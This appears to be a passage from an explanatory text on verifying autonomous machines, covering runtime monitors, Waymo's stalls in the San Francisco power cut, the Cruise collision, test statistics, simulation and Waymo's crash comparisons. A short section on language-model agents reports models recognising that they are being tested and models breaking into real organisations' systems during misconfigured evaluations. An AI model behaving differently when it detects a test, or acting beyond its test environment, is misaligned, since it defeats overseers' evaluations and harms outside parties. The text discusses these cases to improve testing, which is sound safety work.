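The number of successful runs also limits how low the guaranteed false-alarm rate can be. Agia used ten for the real robot. Even if an engineer sets the threshold at the highest score among those runs, a new successful run has a one in 11 chance of exceeding it. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 1% takes at least 99 runs. The guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the old ones, so false alarms may become more common in unfamiliar conditions.

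A monitor's usefulness also depends on how often failures occur. Suppose a robot fails in 1% of its runs, and its monitor catches every failure but also flags 10% of successes. In 1,000 runs, the monitor raises ten correct alarms and 99 false ones. A person who checks each alarm will find nothing wrong about nine times out of ten and may stop paying attention. If the alarm stops the robot automatically, false alarms will stop it about ten times as often as real failures do. Whether automatic stopping is worthwhile depends on how much harm a stop causes.

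### Backup controllers

A monitor can hand control to a simpler controller that engineers can analyse fully. In this arrangement, called a Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the machine most of the time, and the simple one takes over while it can still keep the machine safe.

For example, suppose a learned policy steers a delivery robot with a top speed of 1.5 metres a second, and the robot must never roll off the kerb. The backup controller only brakes, at 1.5 metres per second squared, and the switch takes 0.2 seconds. By the stopping-distance formula used earlier for cars, the robot needs

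1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 1.05 metres

If the monitor always switches while the kerb is at least 1.05 metres away, the robot will stop in time however badly the learned policy behaves. The engineer can prove this without understanding the policy's neural network.

The proof still depends on the pavement's grip, so a backup controller has its own operational design domain. On wet leaves, the brakes might slow the robot at only 0.5 metres per second squared. It would then reach the kerb at about 1.2 metres a second, even though the monitor and the backup controller had both worked as designed. To allow for leaves, the robot would have to switch to the backup controller 2.55 metres from the kerb, which would make it brake constantly on ordinary pavements.

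### The San Francisco power cut

Driverless taxis can also fall back on remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives a car advice or confirmation when it requests help. One person can assist many cars, as long as they don't all need help at the same time.

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). The power cut knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo operated about 1,000 robotaxis in the city. In a filing with the state regulator, it said 829 of its vehicles had spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

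Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars' software treats dark traffic signals as four-way stops, where vehicles stop and then take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many sent requests at once that the staff fell behind. Fortune described videos of some cars stopped at the edge of a junction with their hazard lights on and others stopped in the middle of one, where drivers had to swerve round them.

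Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) traces the evening through text messages between Mayor Lurie and Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. At 4 p.m., the company was still telling reporters that its cars were serving the city. At 5:46 p.m., Lurie wrote that a Waymo car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. At 8:24 p.m., Mawakana told him all the locations he had reported were clear.

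Waymo's robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to company data that city officials later cited (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo had only 829 in the area, so the figure must count stoppages, with some cars stopping more than once. SFCTA also reports that at least three vehicles directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

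People had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand. In two cases, first responders moved the car, as KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

### Why the requests overwhelmed the staff

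Such a service can fail quickly. In an invented example, 20 assistants each answer one request a minute, and the fleet normally sends five requests a minute. If the cars send requests independently, more than 20 will arrive in fewer than one in ten million minutes, so 20 assistants seem to be enough. A power cut then gives every car the same reason to request help, and the rate rises to 30 a minute. The backlog grows by ten a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to send a request will wait 15 minutes. Some of the waiting cars block junctions, which also holds up the vehicles that could clear them.

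Waymo's staffing is only partly public. According to KQED, the company said it had about 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company declined in January to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline. At a city hearing on 2 March, Waymo again declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

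Accounts differ on how much the mobile network contributed. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the network failed, whereas Waymo blames the surge in requests. Both may have happened, since a car without a connection and a car waiting for a reply would look the same to a bystander. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, and blamed regulators for requiring them to have one.

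Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to move them in a particular order. That is difficult if the software and the remote assistants treat each car as a separate problem.

According to Wang, Waymo can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so cars at dark signals don't need to request remote help. This removes the cause of the December backlog, but another emergency could make every car request help at once for a different reason. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophe. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage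 raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes both.

Stalled Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations, long after the power cut. The mayor then asked California for statewide standards covering emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Since 1 July, a state law had required operators to connect first responders to a human within 30 seconds. Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) reports on proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

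A faster hotline helps only after a car is in the way. A time limit on each request would help sooner. For example, the car could pull over if nobody answers within 30 seconds, although pulling over can also cause harm.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to about 7 mph (11 km/h), and stopped with her still beneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

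Exponent, an engineering firm that took part in an investigation commissioned by Cruise, traced the second movement to an estimation error. The software misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car and tried to clear the lane. It was also no longer tracking the woman, so the planner had no information that she was under the car.

Clearing the lane is often sensible after a minor collision, because a stationary car may cause another crash. The ICRC notes that even an immediate stop can be dangerous for a self-driving car on a busy highway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that moving with a person under the car does 1,000 units of harm, while staying in the lane does 1 unit on a quiet street and 20 on a freeway. The car should move only if the probability that someone is underneath is below 0.1% on the street or 2% on the freeway. After a car has hit a pedestrian and lost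 track of her, any reasonable estimate would be above both figures.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct how their software responded after a collision. By then California had suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. Losing permission to operate eventually led Cruise to shut down its service, according to Cyprus Mail.

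A safer rule would keep the car still after any contact with a person until a human had checked around and beneath it. On a city street, a remote assistant might check through the car's cameras, if they covered the right place, or someone at the scene might do it. The rule would depend on how quickly a person could respond, and in a citywide emergency the car might have to wait in the road along with other cars.

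## Predicting behaviour before deployment

Developers have to decide whether a machine is ready before they see how it behaves in service. Most of their evidence comes from tests, which consist of a limited number of trials under chosen conditions. To predict how the machine will behave in later use, developers combine test results with statistics, simulation and mathematical proof, all of which depend on assumptions about the environment.

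### What a test without failures can show

Suppose a delivery robot makes an emergency stop correctly in all of 1,000 trials. Its failure rate could still be above zero. If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the probability that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

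If a robot completes n emergency-stop trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, where 3 is the rounded value of −ln(0.05). For 1,000 trials the bound is 0.3%, because a robot that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. If robots in service made 100,000 emergency stops a month, passing all 1,000 trials would be compatible with as many as 300 failures a month. A single failure during the trials would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

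Independence is hard to achieve. Suppose engineers run 100 trials on each of ten pavements, and whether the robot stops in time depends entirely on how slippery the pavement is. Repeating the trial on the same pavement gives no new information, so there are effectively only ten trials. The bound is then 26%, and more trials on those ten pavements would not lower it.

### How far a car must drive to prove it is safe

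*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

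The table gives the distances that Kalra and Paddock calculated for this and two harder tasks, in millions of miles.

| What the test has to establish | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8,800 | 125 | 51 |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11,000 | 161 | 65 |

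Measuring a death rate takes many more miles than showing that it is below a limit, because the random variation in a count shrinks only slowly relative to the count as it grows. Estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Detecting a 20% reduction in deaths from driverless cars would take 11 billion miles, and detecting a 5% reduction would take 215 billion.

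Even a safe fleet could easily fail the death-free test. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. That chance would rise to 22% for a fleet with half the human death rate and 74% for one with a tenth of it. Crashes and injuries are common enough to measure in tests, but a low crash rate does not guarantee a low death rate, since a car might avoid minor collisions and still mishandle the rare situations that kill people.

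Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complains that their paper omits two aerospace papers that made this argument almost 25 years earlier, one by Butler and Finelli and one by Littlewood and Strigini.

Large fleets have since made these distances easier to cover. At the pace Kalra and Paddock assumed, 3,000 cars would drive 275 million miles in five months, but by then members of the public would be riding in them. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Les quotes a contributor to the same mailing list who compares the problem with aviation. A regulator can see in retrospect that most large airliners have had low accident rates. It is harder to decide, at certification, whether a new type will be one of the rare ones that kill many passengers.

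### When the conditions or the software change

All these distances depend on the assumption that the cars will later drive in the test conditions. When another engineer read a required distance off RAND's graph, Thomas (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle* that it holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as for human drivers.

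Suppose that 1% of the 275 million death-free miles were in snow. With only 2.75 million miles in snow, the upper bound on the death rate in snow is 109 per 100 million miles, 100 times the human rate. If the company moved the fleet to a town where 30% of driving is in snow, the test would rule out only overall death rates above about 33 per 100 million miles.

Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that every software update, perhaps weekly, and every change in the cars' surroundings may invalidate previous experience. RAND's hypothetical 100 cars would cover 420,000 miles in a week. If engineers counted only the miles since the last update, a week without a death would give an upper bound on the cars' death rate more than 600 times the human rate. Discarding all the earlier miles would be too strict, because most updates leave most of the software unchanged. But no simple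 formula gives the value of those miles, since a small change can alter behaviour in situations the engineers did not consider.

The human benchmark also changes over time. According to Kalra and Paddock, the US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Koopman adds that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering benchmark, such as an average that includes riskier kinds of driving than their own cars do.

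### Estimating surprises that nobody has seen

The 3/n rule deals with failures that engineers have already defined. A street also produces situations that are on nobody's list, and a test log contains some information about how common these are. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a way to extract it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If N₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once in n encounters, then

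P(next encounter is of a new kind) ≈ N₁/n

Suppose a delivery robot has logged 10,000 encounters, and 40 kinds of encounter, such as meeting a man carrying a mattress, appear only once. The next encounter has about a 0.4% chance (40 in 10,000) of being a kind not in the log. At 1,000 encounters a day, the robot would at first meet about four new kinds a day.

The rule works because the next encounter is much like one removed at random from the log and compared with the remaining 9,999. Of the 10,000 logged encounters, 40 are the only one of their kind, so an encounter removed at random has a 0.4% chance of having no match among the rest. The next real encounter has about the same chance of being new to the log.

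The estimate depends on how finely engineers sort the encounters. If they count mattresses and wardrobes as one kind, "person with furniture", fewer kinds will have appeared only once and the estimate will fall, even though the street hasn't changed. Engineers should therefore define kinds by whether the machine needs to respond differently. The estimate also covers only the probability of a new situation, not how dangerous it will be. And it assumes that the next encounter arises under the same conditions as the earlier ones, so a log from July is a poor basis for estimating how many new kinds of encounter will appear in January.

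### The long tail of rare conditions

Safety expert Philip Koopman has argued since at least 2018 that rare conditions may be too numerous to fix one by one. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compares two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. Both cars then complete a billion miles of tests, and engineers fix every kind of surprise that occurred.

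| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises during the tests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds that occurred | All 100, about ten times each | About 1,000 |
| Kinds that occurred exactly once | Almost none | About 990 |
| Chance that the next surprise is new | Almost zero | About 99% |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | Very long | 1.01 million miles |

In the second case, a billion miles of tests and about 1,000 successful repairs make the car 1% better. The two cars have the same failure rate before the repairs, so an engineer could not tell them apart by counting surprises alone, but could do so with the Good–Turing rule, which uses the number of kinds of surprise that occurred once.

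The example assumes that each repair removes one kind of surprise. If a repair for a fallen ladder also enabled the car to avoid fallen branches and loose pipes, 1,000 repairs could remove far more than 1,000 kinds. The right degree of pessimism therefore depends on how widely repairs generalise and on whether real surprises follow a heavy-tailed distribution (Koopman wrote "Heavy Tail Distribution?" on his slide, with the question mark).

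Koopman is less tentative in his more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, where he argues that there are, for practical purposes, infinitely many edge cases, partly because ordinary things can combine in unfamiliar ways. For example, a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign and a construction worker holding a portable one both involve a person, a pole and a sign. The car should stop at the fixed sign and go when the way is clear, but at the portable one it should wait until the worker turns the sign round. He adds that retraining does not always work, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses.

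*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that simply driving a car and fixing each failure may never make it acceptably safe, so the car also needs a way to detect when it has met something unexpected. The safety case then has to cover runtime monitors and remote assistance, including their weaknesses.

A rare condition can also affect many cars at once. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) points out that if the condition depends on the date, the weather or the place, engineers may not have time to fix a fault between its first appearance in one car and its appearance in many others. In the San Francisco power cut, for example, Waymo had no time to repair the software after the first car stalled and before the others did.

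### Searching for failures in simulation

A simulator can run thousands of copies of the machine's software at once, but this does not make each run more likely to fail. DNV, an assurance company with a commercial interest in better tests, warns in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that if failures are rare, a developer can spend most of the testing budget on uneventful runs. Liu and Feng (2022) named this problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*.

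Developers can search for failures deliberately in simulation. To test how a car responds when another cuts in ahead of it, a search program varies the gap, the speeds and the timing, measures how close the cars come to touching, and then tries settings similar to those that brought them closest. A few hundred runs can reveal a crash that would take millions of runs to appear in random traffic.

The most influential recent work on this problem is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). A neural network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car under test. Every tenth of a second, it selected a lane change or one of 31 rates of acceleration for each vehicle, and it received a reward whenever the tested car crashed. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, made no progress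 because nothing dangerous could happen in 99.3% of the moments in the training data. After the researchers discarded those moments, the network learned to cause crashes. In one crash, three vehicles closed in on the car together from the front and both rear corners.

This kind of search can find possible failures, which helps engineers fix them. It does not measure how often those failures would happen in traffic, where three drivers seldom box in a fourth. A search that finds no failures does not prove that the car is safe, because it may have missed the situations in which the car would fail.

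### Oversampling rare events

Engineers can also use importance sampling, which makes rare events more common in the simulator and then corrects the results for that change. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous cut-in happens on one trip in 10,000 and that 10% of such cut-ins cause a crash. The true crash rate is then one in 100,000 trips, so it would take about 3 million ordinary simulated trips to produce 30 crashes.

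If engineers instead put a cut-in into half the trips, 1,000 trips produce about 50 crashes. Cut-ins are now 5,000 times as common as on the road, so each of these crashes counts as only 1/5,000 of a crash. The estimate is 50/5,000 crashes in 1,000 trips, or one in 100,000, which is correct. In general,

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) × sum over all runs i of crash(i) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is everything the surrounding traffic does in run i, crash(i) is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise, P is the probability of that behaviour on the road, and q is its probability in the altered simulation.

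The correction works only if q is above zero for every situation that could cause a crash. If the altered simulation never includes a cyclist riding the wrong way, crashes with such cyclists are missing from the estimate, and weighting cannot add them back. A situation that q makes too rare may not appear in a typical batch of runs, so most batches give an estimate that is too low.

Feng and colleagues trained a network to make simulated traffic more dangerous. Most simulated drivers still behaved as in recorded traffic, but selected drivers made a hostile manoeuvre at selected moments, with a probability the network had learned. Each basic test covered 400 metres of a two-lane highway. The tested software crashed about once in 6.3 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic and about once in 310 in the altered traffic. Estimating the crash rate in ordinary traffic to within 30% took about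 91,000 tests in the altered traffic instead of 190 million in ordinary traffic, a reduction by a factor of about 2,100. For trips of 25 kilometres, the factor was about 940.

The group also drove a real Lincoln car on two test tracks among virtual vehicles, which a computer synchronised with the car's movements. The crash estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. By the paper's calculation, this would have taken more than 20 million tests on each track with ordinary traffic.

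When the network gathered its training data with the same policy it was improving, the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. The researchers avoided this by collecting data with a separate, fixed policy. They could detect the error only because they had also run 234 million ordinary simulated tests for comparison, which a developer using the faster method would normally want to skip.

### How well simulated crash rates match real ones

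Feng and colleagues call their estimates "unbiased", meaning that on average they equal the results from ordinary simulated traffic. This does not mean that the simulated traffic matches a real road. If the model underestimates by a factor of ten how often drivers cut in, importance sampling will quickly produce a precise estimate that carries the same error. The researchers also varied only the road layout and the moving vehicles, so their crash rates don't account for fog, ice or faded lane markings.

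Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* that current traffic models often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates, even after calibration on real data. They attribute this largely to a poor representation of rare, extreme behaviour, and propose a formula with one or two parameters to describe such behaviour in both human drivers and autonomous vehicles.

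The choice of formula can greatly change a prediction. Suppose one driver in 100 brakes more than one second late, and engineers need to know how many brake more than two seconds late. If lateness follows a bell curve centred on zero, the answer is about one in 600,000. If it follows a power law in which doubling the delay divides the probability by 16, the answer is one in 1,600. The two curves give similar probabilities for the delays that a small sample of drivers would contain, but the power law predicts more than 350 times as many delays of over two seconds, the delays that cause crashes.

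Engineers can test a simulator by rerunning real trips in it, with the same starting positions and actions, and comparing the results with what happened. Crashes are rare, so the comparison usually has to rely on near misses. If the simulator produces the right numbers of near misses with one second and with half a second to spare, that is reasonable evidence that its number for a quarter of a second is also right. It is weaker evidence about collisions that begin differently, such as those in which the car never detects the other vehicle and so doesn't try to avoid it.

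The simulator also has to include the relevant part of the world, such as the crater rim that ispace's landing simulations did not adequately cover. Learned world simulators could reduce the work of modelling such detail by hand. These neural networks train on recordings of actions and camera images, then generate the images that would follow from a new action, so the machine under test receives something close to real camera input. But the recordings contain very few crashes, so the network may generate a plausible image of a pedestrian stepping clear because that is what nearly always happened in them. Each generated image also becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors can build up as they do in a learned policy. If the simulator and the machine learned from the same recordings, both may lack the same rare events, and the tests will not reveal the gap.

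How accurate a simulator has to be depends on its use. Suppose two robot policies succeed 90% and 80% of the time in reality, but 70% and 60% of the time in a learned simulator. The simulator ranks them correctly, so it can help a developer choose between them. But it overestimates the first policy's failure rate by a factor of three and the second's by a factor of two, and a safety decision depends on those rates. Evidence that simulated and real scores rise and fall together therefore supports using a simulator to compare policies much better than it supports using one to judge their safety.

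### What a formal proof guarantees

Tests and simulations sample a few of the possible situations, whereas formal verification proves that a machine meets a precise requirement in every situation that a mathematical model allows. The requirement can apply to a whole activity, not just its final state. In Quartey's example, a robot has to carry a book to a sofa while avoiding a certain region. Software can check such a requirement, or construct a plan that meets it, but only under a given model.

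For example, suppose a delivery robot must never touch a person while it is moving. It travels at 1 metre a second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 0.7 metres and 1.2 seconds to stop. The engineers assume that people move at no more than 2 metres a second, a very fast walk, so a person can cover at most 2.4 metres while the robot is stopping. If the robot starts to brake whenever anyone comes within 2.4 + 0.7 = 3.1 metres, it will always stop before contact.

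The proof holds for every path a person might take, including paths that nobody has recorded. This is an advantage over testing, because no number of successful trials could reduce the upper bound to zero. But the proof does not cover a child who runs towards the robot at 3 metres a second, which is faster than it assumes people move. She reaches the robot after about 0.8 seconds, when it is still moving at 0.4 metres a second, even though the software has followed its rule exactly and the proof contains no mistake.

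Raising the assumed speed to 3 metres a second would cover most children, but it would require a distance of 4.3 metres and make the robot stop constantly on a busy pavement. The proof also assumes that the robot detects everyone within that distance, which is much harder to prove because nobody has a complete mathematical description of what a person looks like to a camera. Engineers can prove, for example, that a recognition network gives the same answer when every pixel in a particular image changes by up to 1%. Turning the camera by 5 degrees changes many pixels by far more, so the proof does not cover it.

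The robot can check some of the assumptions while it is operating. If it measures a person moving faster than 2 metres a second, it can slow down, because a slower robot needs less room. The check is useful only if the robot measures the speed early enough, and it cannot cover an assumption that the designers never wrote down.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction provides a weaker guarantee but does not need a model of how people move. It turns the past errors of any predictor into a margin for its next prediction. Suppose a robot has predicted where 99 pedestrians would be one second later, and the engineers sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the 95th error is 0.8 metres, they draw a circle of that radius around each new prediction. The next pedestrian has at least a 95% chance of being inside the circle.

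The reason is a simple symmetry. If the next pedestrian is like the first 99, her error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 95 of those places it is no larger than 0.8 metres. For n past errors and a permitted miss rate of α, the radius is the error at position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

The predictor can be a neural network that nobody understands. It can even be inaccurate, because larger past errors produce a larger circle. Agia used the same reasoning to set the alarm threshold of his robot monitor from a few successful runs.

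The guarantee requires the new case and the old ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Engineers who collected the 99 errors on weekday mornings have no guarantee for a Saturday night, when people leave bars and walk less predictably. The actual rate might then be 80% instead of 95%, and the calculation would not show the drop.

The guarantee is also an average over everyone the robot meets. If 5% of pedestrians are children, the circles could contain 97% of adults but only 57% of children and still reach 95% overall. Engineers can calculate a separate radius for children if they have enough examples of children and the robot can recognise them.

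The robot's own behaviour can also break the condition. Suppose the engineers record the errors while the robot keeps 2 metres away from everyone. With the new circles, its planner calculates that it can safely pass at 1 metre, and pedestrians start to swerve because it comes so close. They no longer move as they did in the recordings, so using the guarantee makes the errors grow.

One variant enlarges the circle after each miss and shrinks it slightly after each success. Over a long period, its miss rate approaches the target even if people's behaviour changes. However, this guarantee covers only the long-run average, so misses may cluster in the first minutes after a change, when the robot most needs accurate margins.

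### Test environments for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with software tools, such as a web browser or a command line. Testers can easily imitate its surroundings, which are largely text and files, but the model may detect signs of a test, such as a company whose employees have no past emails. The developers Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported cases in which a model wrote that a task looked like a test. The 3/n rule assumes that the conditions of testing match those of later use, and this assumption fails if an agent behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose an agent leaks private data in none of 1,000 tests but recognises every one of them as a test. The upper bound of 0.3% then applies only to situations that the agent recognises as tests, not to ordinary use. More realistic tests would help, though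 testers can remove only the clues they know about.

Operators may also be mistaken about the environment. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations. The same attacks would have been harmless in a sealed test network. Engineers can reduce this risk without having to predict the agent's behaviour, by checking that the test network is isolated before each run and monitoring its outgoing connections.

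## What driverless fleets have shown in service

Once a machine is in public use, its operator can count failures instead of predicting them. Waymo's robotaxis have the largest public record of any driverless fleet. They crash much less often than human drivers on city streets, but two faults, with school buses and freeway construction zones, recurred after software updates meant to fix them.

### Waymo's crash comparison

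Waymo publishes a regularly updated comparison between its cars and human drivers. The latest edition covers 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) driven without a human driver up to June 2026. The cars drove 92 million of these miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The company estimates how many crashes of each kind human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

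| Kind of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

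The counts in the first three rows are derived from Waymo's published percentages and differences. Waymo plots its own 95% intervals on charts, but the ranges in the table are a rough calculation from the counts that treats the human figures as exact and the crashes as independent. Three serious crashes, for example, are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over this distance, or 1% to 15% of the 58 expected. The count of three may also rise, because Waymo classes a crash as serious only on the basis of a police report and lists the severity as "unknown" until it obtains one.

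The reductions differ a lot by type of crash. There were 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, against an expected 72. Rear-end injury crashes fell less, to 88 against an expected 169, and make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. A driverless car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front, but it can do much less to stop the driver behind from hitting it.

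### Matching the human benchmark to the streets

Human drivers crash more often in some places than in others, so the comparison depends on which human miles Waymo uses. The company starts with police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and leaves out freeways. It then weights each area by how much its own cars drive there:

benchmark = sum over all areas a of (Waymo's share of miles in a) × (human crash rate in a)

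Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs, and drive 80% of their miles in the suburbs. Their citywide average is then 2.8. If robotaxis drive 70% of their miles in the centre, the right benchmark for them is 4.8, the rate human drivers would have on the same mix of streets. A robotaxi fleet with a rate of 2.8 would match the citywide average, but its rate would be 42% below that benchmark.

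Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Los Angeles (65%) mainly because the human benchmarks differ. Waymo's injury-crash rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, whereas the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

Human drivers also fail to report about 32% of their injury crashes to the police, whereas Waymo must report any crash in which someone alleges an injury. The company therefore multiplies the human injury crash rate by about 1.5. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries include no such adjustment.

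Comparisons with human drivers can also change depending on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. The United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so it compares them with the human rate of crashed vehicles in each area. Using the rate of crashes instead would make the fleet look almost twice as bad relative to human drivers.

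The comparison still has limits. People crash more often late at night, but Waymo cannot match the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. None of the five areas gets much snow. The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. That makes it suitable for measuring how a robotaxi changes the risk on today's streets, but not for comparing the robotaxi with a sober and attentive driver. The age of the cars seems to matter little. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, injury claims were 92% lower than for human-driven vehicles in general and 90% lower than for recent models.

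*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that the validity of any comparison of crashes per mile depends on the benchmark, the place and the operating conditions. Waymo has dealt with place more thoroughly than with the other factors. It also publishes the data behind its figures, so other researchers can check them.

### Independent checks

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, took a different approach to unreported crashes. The researchers read the written account of each driverless-car crash in the federal database from July 2021 to December 2024. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company name on its side. After removing duplicates,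 incidents off public roads, cases that were not really crashes, and cases in which a person was driving, they had 736 crashes, of which they judged only 22% to be reportable or possibly reportable.

Waymo's cars had 64 of these reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. According to Smart Cities Dive, this is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Based on the crash count alone, the 95% range for the reduction is roughly 60% to 76%. That range does not include the uncertainty in the researchers' judgements. Two of the three had to agree on each case, and they discussed the rest, but another team might have judged some cases differently.

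The IIHS result is smaller than Waymo's 82% partly because it covers reportable crashes, many of which are minor. For injuries alone, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 81%. In San Francisco, however, IIHS found 35% fewer reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. These figures cover different outcomes and periods. In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues also used the human crash rate for the whole urbanised area, which would make a fleet that concentrates on the densest streets look worse. Both studies depend on mileage that Waymo reports itself.

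*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types for automated driving systems (ADS) and human drivers, which doesn't require mileage data. Jang used a language model to sort the companies' crash descriptions into the categories used for human crashes, then compared crashes from 2021–2024 with a national sample of police reports. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, whereas human drivers did each equally often.

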